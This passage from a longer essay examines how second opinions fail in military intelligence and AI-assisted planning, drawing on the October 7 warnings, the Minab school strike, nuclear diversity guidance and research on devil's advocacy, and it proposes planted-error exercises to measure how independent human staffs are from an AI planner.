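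Lower-ranking personnel had more specific evidence. Lawfare describes a young noncommissioned officer who wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids. Soldiers who watched the border reported suspicious activity near the fence, including attempts to disable cameras. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email from a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, saying that the plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

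The head of the devil's advocate unit had the authority to disagree and a reason why Hamas might attack, while junior soldiers had evidence of how it might do so. If someone had combined the two, the warning would have been much harder to dismiss. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that staff circulated single-source reports without context. It cites a former head of the unit, who said that strategic warning has to combine all sources. It also blames a hierarchy that showed little respect for women and junior personnel and encouraged people to suppress dissent.

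Most of the people who received these warnings believed that Hamas was deterred. According to The Jerusalem Post, military intelligence sources said that the army, the security service Shin Bet and the political leadership had all failed to consider a mass invasion. Officials rejected contrary information or reinterpreted it to fit their belief. These organisations were separate and had their own sources, but their shared belief determined how they interpreted them.

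Each such step could look reasonable on the last night before the attack. Michigan Public (2025) summarises Shin Bet's findings about 45 Israeli SIM cards that became active in Gaza from the evening of October 5. Agents discounted the signal because a similar number had become active a year earlier and no attack had followed. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes an army investigation that also found intelligence officers had an innocent explanation for every sign that night, usually that similar things had happened before. Shin Bet sent a team south before dawn, but it was prepared for a limited infiltration, not an invasion.

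SIM cards that become active every autumn are weak evidence of an attack, so dismissing that one signal was defensible. The mistake was judging each sign separately against the same comforting belief. Five weak signs can add up to a strong warning if they are independent, but not if a single assumption explains them all away.

The case is discouraging for anyone designing a safeguard because the unit worked as intended but did not change what the decision-makers did. Its assessment was right when the main one was wrong, and it reached them at least eleven days before the attack. They may have discounted it because disagreeing was the unit's job, a problem that experiments on assigned critics have examined. They may also have judged, not unreasonably, that an undated warning did not justify reinforcing a whole border. The public accounts do not let us distinguish between these explanations.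 Much of the evidence also comes from organisations investigating their own failures, and the account of the four warnings comes from a letter that the unit's head wrote two months after the attack.

### The school in Minab

AI has since become part of the systems that process such evidence. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by November 26. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike.

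Press reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. The United States had listed the building as part of a naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst recorded in 2019 that the site had changed. The note went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the government had information that its checks never used, as in Belgrade.

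The role of AI in the strike on an Iranian school is disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed several causes, including cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on the Maven targeting system. Some personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the human analysts who compiled the target lists. If the report about Maven is right, people relied on a check that nobody was doing, which is different from a person and a machine making the same mistake.

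### What inquiries leave out

These cases show how second opinions can fail, but not how often they do. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but when a reviewer corrects a wrong coordinate, the only trace may be an edited line in a file.

Studying only the strikes that went wrong could make review look much less reliable than it is. Suppose that analysts propose 100 wrong locations and reviewers catch 95 of them. The other five lead to strikes on the wrong buildings, and investigators examine only those five. Someone who read only their reports would conclude that review never works, because it failed in every case they examined, although it caught the other 95 errors.

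Hamre testified that American forces struck more than 900 targets in the war against Yugoslavia, and that the Chinese embassy was the only one misidentified while planners were developing the target. This may be because reviewers caught many other errors or because analysts made hardly any. To tell which, the Pentagon would have had to count the errors reviewers corrected as well as those they missed.

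Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The 1997 report with the embassy's address, the wall in the satellite image and the SIM cards stand out because investigators knew what to look for. Officials at the time saw them among many other reports, some of which suggested the opposite. Investigators seldom count similar warnings that came to nothing. The SIM cards from 2022 are an exception, but they are on record only because of what happened a year later.

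The officer's doubts about the Belgrade target are also on record only because the strike went ahead. If the officer had got through to Naples on May 5 with the new information, planners would probably have corrected the location, and Congress would have had no reason to hold a hearing.

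## What independent information, methods and people would require

Several of the second opinions in these cases relied on the same records or beliefs as the judgments under review. Nuclear engineers have long worried about the same kind of failure, because a software error copied into all the systems that can shut down or cool a reactor could disable them together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore expects plant owners to search for shared weaknesses. If one could disable a safety function, the owner has to provide a different means of protection that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

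### Six kinds of diversity in a nuclear plant

*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, which Preckshot wrote for the NRC in 1994, divides diversity into six kinds. The table adds the nearest planning equivalent for each, an analogy that is not part of the guidance.

| Kind | What differs in a reactor | Nearest equivalent in planning | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
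| Design | Technology, such as analog and digital circuits | Officers and an AI planner | Loose |
| Equipment | Manufacturer or type of computer | AI planners from two companies | Loose |
| Functional | Physical means, such as control rods and boron | Crossing by bridge and by ferry | Close |
| Human | People and companies that design and test the system | Officers from different headquarters or countries | Fairly close |
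| Signal | Quantities measured, such as pressure and neutron flux | A database entry and an engineer's measurement | Close |
| Software | Algorithms and logic | Different planning methods | Fairly close |

An AI planner may have learned from the officers' own manuals, so the planner and the officers may be less independent of each other than two different technologies, such as analog and digital circuits. Two AI planners from different companies also provide little independence, since different models often make the same errors. Preckshot similarly warns that two hardware suppliers may buy the same circuit board from one manufacturer and put their own labels on it.

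"Human diversity" concerns who designed, built and tested each system, not whether a person checks a machine. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) renamed it "life-cycle diversity" to prevent that confusion. Preckshot ranks a different company above a different management team in the same company, and both above different engineers under the same managers, because managers control the resources and the working culture. By that ranking, two planning teams under one chief of staff would differ less than teams from two headquarters.

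According to the 2010 report, plant owners who tried to apply the six kinds of diversity typically concluded that human diversity was the one they could claim with the least regulatory uncertainty. A headquarters might be tempted to make the same choice, because naming different officers is easier than finding different information.

However, the NRC report does not treat different people or technologies as a substitute for different information. It recommends three combinations of diversity: an analog system with a digital one, two distinct digital technologies, or two kinds of microprocessor. All three also include different functions and signals. Preckshot points out that reactor operators depend on accurate sensors just as the automatic systems do, so an operator who reads a faulty gauge cannot correct a computer that reads the same gauge.

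The guidance offers no numbers that a headquarters could use. According to the 2010 report, nobody can yet measure how much a given kind of diversity reduces joint failures, so it relies on expert judgment and on practice in nuclear plants and other industries. A reactor is also an easier case, because engineers can list most of the accidents it must withstand and can usually make it safe by shutting it down. The NRC is still working on the common-cause problem and revised its instructions to reviewers in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

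### Finding the facts that every plan needs

Preckshot's procedure for finding shared weaknesses may be more useful to a headquarters than the six kinds. The analyst draws the protection system as a set of blocks, such as computers and networks, then assumes that one block fails in every redundant part of the system at once and produces the most harmful credible output. If the plant would remain safe, the analyst moves on to the next block. The analyst does not need to work out how the block might fail, which would take far too long for software.

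Staff officers could do the same with the inputs to their plans. They would list every fact, assumption and constraint in the machine's plan and their own, suppose each in turn is wrong in the worst credible way, and cross out the plans that would fail. In the river example, a mined valley road eliminates only the machine's plan, but a weak bridge eliminates all three, so the bridge is the first thing to check.

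This takes no new intelligence and could fit into the wargame the staff already holds, but it depends on the list being complete. The officers can test the bridge's load rating because it appears in their plans, but they cannot test a constraint that an AI summary left out, or a possibility that neither side mentioned, such as Taiwan in the War College exercise. Finding those requires information from elsewhere.

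### What would expose the false load rating

Preckshot also ranks ways of making signals diverse. The best is to measure different quantities by different physical effects, and the weakest is to measure the same quantity with another set of similar sensors. Looking up the bridge in a second database that copied its entry from the first would be weaker still, because nobody would have measured anything again.

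A headquarters can get separate information in several ways, and they would have different effects on the false rating.

| Measure | Effect on the false rating |
|---|---|
| Send an engineer to inspect and measure the bridge | Exposes it |
| Ask a unit near the bridge | Exposes it only if the unit knows what the bridge can carry |
| Read the original engineering reports | Exposes it if the error arose after the survey, and reveals any warning note |
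| Trace the rating to its origin | Shows that it comes from one old survey, but not that it is wrong |
| Write the problem statement from the commander's intent | Does not expose it, but may lead to a plan that avoids the bridge |

Whether contacting units directly gets around a faulty database depends on what the officer asks. A truck company that crossed yesterday could honestly report that the bridge is fine, even if it can't hold heavier vehicles. A unit that has never tested the bridge might look up the rating in the shared database and read it back. The officer should therefore ask how the unit knows, and what the heaviest vehicle to cross was.

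Reading original reports helps a staff catch errors introduced after the reports were written. If a clerk mistyped a bridge's rating or an AI summary dropped the surveyor's note, an officer who reads the survey can find the problem. But if the surveyor misjudged the bridge, the survey will contain the same mistake. A staff can't read every original, but it could read the ones behind the few facts that every plan needs.

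Tracing can show that apparent confirmation is only repetition. If the database, the route study and the AI's summary all give the same rating, an officer might count three sources, but the trace would lead back to one survey. An intelligence service that has to conceal its sources could give each one a code number, so that readers could see that two reports came from the same source without learning who it was. This would have made the repetition in Curveball's reports easier to see, though it would not have exposed him as a fabricator.

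For the problem statement to be independent, one or two officers would need to read the commander's intent and the order from higher headquarters before seeing any machine-drafted analysis. They would write down what the force has to achieve and what they would need to know. If the intent is to hold the junction, their statement might be "get enough force to the junction to hold it", which allows for using ferries or sending lighter troops ahead. They would then compare their statement with the machine's version, and the staff could investigate any differences. This protection is weaker if an AI system at the higher headquarters drafted the order, because the officers would then read that system's framing along with the intent.

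The inspection is also the strongest of these measures against forged data. Unlike the others, though, it may show the enemy where the brigade plans to cross, because engineers can be seen measuring the bridge. The headquarters might have to inspect several crossings to hide its choice.

### Planning by a different method

A staff could also use a different planning method from the machine's, such as working on a paper map or playing through the operation by hand. This would make a real difference only if it changed the reasoning. For software, Preckshot ranks different algorithms and logic highest and a different programming language lowest. Filling in a different template with the same chain of deductions might be the planning equivalent of a new language.

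*Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sookermany and Slensvik, 2026) describes several different ways armed forces reason about operations. Anglo-American planners tend to analyse an enemy's "center of gravity", breaking its strengths down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities to find a decisive place to strike. In the German tradition, a commander chooses a main effort by judging the situation as it develops, and subordinates have wide freedom to act. Soviet planners coordinated forces across great depth to put pressure on the enemy's whole system at once. Chinese writing on "systems destruction warfare" also concentrates on disrupting the whole system rather than a single decisive point.

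Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach operational art at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, report that student teams who follow standard procedures often converge quickly on similar analyses and courses of action. When instructors pushed teams to ask what sustained the enemy or how its leaders saw risk, their view of the situation often changed. In several exercises, the teams that spent longer on the problem reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. The two instructors give no counts and do not say which conclusions were better, but their experience suggests that the procedure itself can make separate teams think alike.

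They also argue that current AI fits the center-of-gravity tradition best, because that tradition breaks a problem into parts that a machine can map and model. If they are right, officers who use the same analysis as the machine add little variety, and officers who plan in another tradition might add more.

A plan made with a different method would still fail if it relied on the same false fact. An Anglo-American planner might identify the enemy's supply route through the junction as a critical vulnerability and send the tanks over the bridge to cut it. A planner in the German tradition might make the crossing the main effort. But both planners, like the players in a manual wargame, would take the bridge's rating from the same database.

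The method could help indirectly by making a plan depend less on the bridge. A planner who wants pressure at many points might use three crossings, so the brigade could lose one and still get across. Planners who ask what would have to be true for the plan to work would at least identify the rating as something to check. So a change of method protects against poor reasoning and narrow framing, but it protects against a false fact only when it leads someone to check the fact or stop relying on it.

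### Officers who have learned different things

Officers from another service or an allied force bring different habits. A Space Force officer might have suggested a satellite sooner to the Air Force sergeant who automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft. A combat engineer from an allied army may have learned to distrust bridge ratings based on old surveys. Officers who have not trained on the AI planner are also less likely to have absorbed its way of framing problems.

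Choosing people by uniform or nationality is only a rough way to find different views. Allied officers may have attended the same staff colleges and learned NATO's planning process. Team B came entirely from outside the government's analytic staff, but its best-known panel represented only one segment of opinion. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth likewise says, in an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that demographic diversity does not necessarily bring diversity of opinion.

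Records of past judgments would be a better guide. A headquarters could give officers exercise problems with known answers and pick those who did well on the problems the machine got wrong. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite research by Hollenbeck and colleagues on teams whose members each advise a leader. In those teams, other things being equal, members whose recommendations were uncorrelated or negatively correlated were more valuable together than members who tended to agree. Littlewood and Miller's equation for diverse software leads to the same advice, provided the officer who differs from the machine is not much less reliable.

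### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

A headquarters with no natural dissenter can appoint one. Researchers have mostly tested two methods. In devil's advocacy, someone criticizes a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also propose their own plan, based on opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus in small groups that analysed a business case. Judges rated the groups' assumptions and recommendations. Both techniques did better than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions, but the consensus groups were more satisfied.

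Most later studies also found that structured criticism works better than consensus. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found this among middle managers, who also re-examined their assumptions more when they used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 1990 summary by Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier studies also found both techniques better than expert advice without criticism.

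Researchers disagree about which technique is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a business game, using 16 groups of four students and 8 groups of four managers. The groups that used dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research, and they were more satisfied than the consensus groups. This is weak evidence that the dialectical inquiry groups planned better, because the study had only two groups of managers per technique and used spending as its measure of foresight.

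Structured criticism seems to work largely by drawing out what people in the group already know. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members did on average when working alone. Schweiger and Sandberg concluded that both techniques use members' abilities better than consensus does. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups had to solve a mystery, with the clues divided among their members. Groups with an appointed devil's advocate did much better than those without one.

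In the river example, an appointed critic might therefore get the one officer who remembers the surveyor's note to mention it, but the critic's questions can't bring up the note if nobody in the room has seen it.

Nemeth's experiments compared appointed critics with people who sincerely disagreed. Her own account appears in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Everyone favoured a low award, below $150,000. Each participant then saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance. In one condition, nobody dissented. In the other two, one apparent member argued for a high award with the same arguments, presented in one as a sincere opinion and in the other as a response to the experimenter's request for a devil's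 advocate.

People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for the position they already held. A second experiment, published in 2001, used a management problem and eight rounds of discussion, after which participants proposed as many solutions as they could. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter produced a significant gain in the number or quality of solutions, even compared with the advocate who believed the same thing and used the same words.

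Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot change that person's mind. This may also be why the Israeli devil's advocate unit's warnings had so little effect. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really favoured different options were less prone to seek only information that supported their preference than groups that used devil's advocacy.

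These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, and both could be right. Schweiger and colleagues compared an appointed critic with consensus, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. Nemeth's critics also typed from fixed scripts and could not respond to what others wrote, which may have made them less useful than a critic who can follow up on a weak reply. Her experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether a decision turned out well.

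Together, the studies suggest that a commander should look first for someone who really doubts the plan and appoint a critic only if nobody does. An engineer who has seen the bridge and doubts the plan has separate information, which none of the appointed critics in these experiments had. However, De Dreu and Weingart report that the benefit of disagreement for decisions fades quickly as conflict intensifies.

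The same considerations apply to a red team, a group that a headquarters assigns to challenge a plan or argue the enemy's side. Nemeth doubts that competing teams can reproduce the effect of sincere dissent, but a red team's access to information matters at least as much as its sincerity. The team has to read the plan to attack it, but reading it first may anchor the team's thinking. It would do better to study the mission and list the dangers on its own before receiving the plan and the data behind it. It would also need its own way of getting facts, such as permission to call units or send a patrol. Otherwise, it could show that the plan contradicts the shared database but not that the database is wrong.

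### What independence costs

The most serious objection is that officers who work from separate information may know less. Preckshot makes this point about reactors, arguing that an organisation with little experience of protection systems "may guarantee diversity", but also many basic errors that a more experienced one would avoid.

The trade can still be worthwhile, depending on the commander. In the earlier case, the machine's plan and a well-informed staff's plan each fail 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.8, so both fail in 16.8% of operations. If a less informed staff's plan fails 35% of the time, but independently of the machine's, both plans fail in only 7% of operations.

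The less informed staff therefore looks like much better insurance, but its advantage is much smaller if the commander sometimes picks the wrong plan. If the commander picks the working plan three times out of four when only one works, the less informed staff raises the chance of success by 2.8 percentage points and the well-informed staff by 1.6. If the commander picks correctly less than about 68% of the time, the less informed staff's plan lowers the chance of success, and the commander would do better to always take the machine's plan.

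A headquarters can reduce this disadvantage by withholding the shared packet only at first. The officers would begin with their own sources and record their conclusions, then read everything the machine had and explain each difference. They would end up better informed than either they or the machine would be alone, and the commander would have a record of what they thought before the packet could influence them.

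Another objection is that units benefit from common doctrine. When they share methods and vocabulary, they can carry out an order quickly and predict what their neighbours will do. Sookermany and Slensvik, who want officers to learn several traditions, agree that a lack of shared frameworks usually leads to confusion rather than creativity. A plan from an unfamiliar tradition might share fewer weaknesses with the machine's plan but still fail because the brigade has never practised it.

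But units need common doctrine mainly to carry out a plan, and the officers who look for the plan's weaknesses can briefly work without it. They could analyse the crossing however they liked, then write the order in the standard format. If their analysis leads to ferries, the brigade can carry out the order without knowing how the staff thought of them, as long as it knows how to use ferries.

Independent planning is limited more by a shortage of time and people than by a lack of doctrine. A full rival plan may occupy a team for most of the planning period, and sending officers to check bridges takes them away from other work. Denzel argues in *AI is being misunderstood as a breakthrough in planning. It's not* that with AI in headquarters, the willingness to say no has replaced time as the scarcest resource. That may be true where AI saves hours of paperwork, as it did for the brigade in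 Louisiana, but it is less convincing where commanders use the time saved to make more decisions, as the Air Force's battle managers did when they fitted five or six tasks into the time for one.

When time is short, the best approach is probably partial independence, in which most of the staff work from the shared data and the headquarters seeks separate information only on the few facts that every plan needs. An invented example shows why this can do more good than drafting another plan. Suppose a shared fact is false in 10% of operations, and every plan fails when it is. When the fact is true, each plan fails for its own reasons about 11% of the time, for an overall failure rate of about 20%.

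| What the headquarters has | Every plan fails |
|---|---|
| Two plans | 11.1% |
| Three plans from the same data | 10.1% |
| Two plans, and a check that catches 80% of false shared facts in time to replan | 3.2% |

The third plan helps little because most of the joint failures come from the shared fact, which the check addresses directly. The check's value depends on choosing the right facts to check, and the staff should add a few at random so that an enemy cannot predict the whole list.

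### Planting a known error

A headquarters could measure how independent its staff is by running exercises in which the organisers plant an error and count how many people accept it. Bishop describes a precedent in software, a follow-up to the reactor-protection project in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. For each pair of faults, they divided the rate at which both programs failed by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the actual ratios ranged from far below 1 to far above it.

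In the planning version, the organisers would write a set of scenarios, each with two versions of the briefing packet. One version is accurate. The other contains a single serious error, such as the false bridge rating, a missing constraint or a problem statement that rules out the best solution. The AI planner works from the packet, and three groups of human staffs plan the same operation:

- The first group has the same packet and never sees the AI's plan.
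- The second has the same packet and reads the AI's plan before starting.
- The third has separate information and does not see the AI's plan.

Before the exercise, the organisers decide what counts as failure. For the bridge, failure might be a plan that sends tanks across with neither an inspection nor an alternative. Judges who know the truth then score each plan without knowing which group wrote it. The organisers should also run the AI several times on each packet, since its answers can vary.

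The invented results below are for 100 scenarios with each version of the packet. The AI's plan fails in 10 of the scenarios with the accurate packet and in 80 of those where the packet contains an error.

| Staff | Accurate packet: staff fails | Accurate packet: both fail | Planted error: staff fails | Planted error: both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same packet | 10 | 1 | 70 | 56 |
| Same packet and AI's plan | 10 | 5 | 78 | 72 |
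| Separate information | 20 | 2 | 20 | 16 |

The officers in the first row had no contact with the AI, so their results isolate the effect of the shared packet. They failed far more often when the packet was wrong. Reading the AI's plan made the officers in the second row fail slightly more often than those in the first, and on more of the same scenarios as the AI. Separate information removed the effect of the planted error for the officers in the third row, but they failed twice as often as those in the first when the packet was accurate, because they knew less.

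Organisers who looked only at the scenarios with an error could wrongly conclude that the first group fails independently of the AI. The AI fails in 80% of those scenarios and the group in 70%, so independence predicts 56 joint failures, which is the number in the table. The dependence appears only across all 200 scenarios, where independence predicts 36 joint failures and the table has 57. As in Eckhardt and Lee's result, the failures are dependent because the same thing, here the false packet, makes the problem hard for both sides. For the separately informed staff, independence predicts 18 joint failures, which matches the actual number.

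The pooled figures should not be used as a forecast, because the organisers chose how many packets to corrupt. If 1% of real packets contained such an error, both plans would fail in about 1.6% of operations with the first group and 2.1% with the separately informed one. If 10% did, both would fail in 6.5% and 3.4% of operations, respectively. On these numbers, separate information reduces joint failures once more than about 2.4% of packets are bad. An enemy who can forge data may push the share of bad packets well above that.

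A small trial could detect a large effect. The organisers would need about 15 staffs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 70% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 470 per group to detect a difference between 70% and 78%, which is more than any armed force could spare. A realistic trial could therefore measure the value of separate information but would miss a modest effect of reading the AI's plan.

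If officers know that someone has planted an error, they will check more than they normally do, so most of their packets should be accurate and the organisers should explain the purpose only afterwards. If the organisers hand the third group the bridge's true load rating, the exercise won't show whether officers would have looked for it themselves. It would be fairer to give that group an engineer to send, a telephone and a stack of original reports, and to record whether anyone uses them to ask about the bridge.
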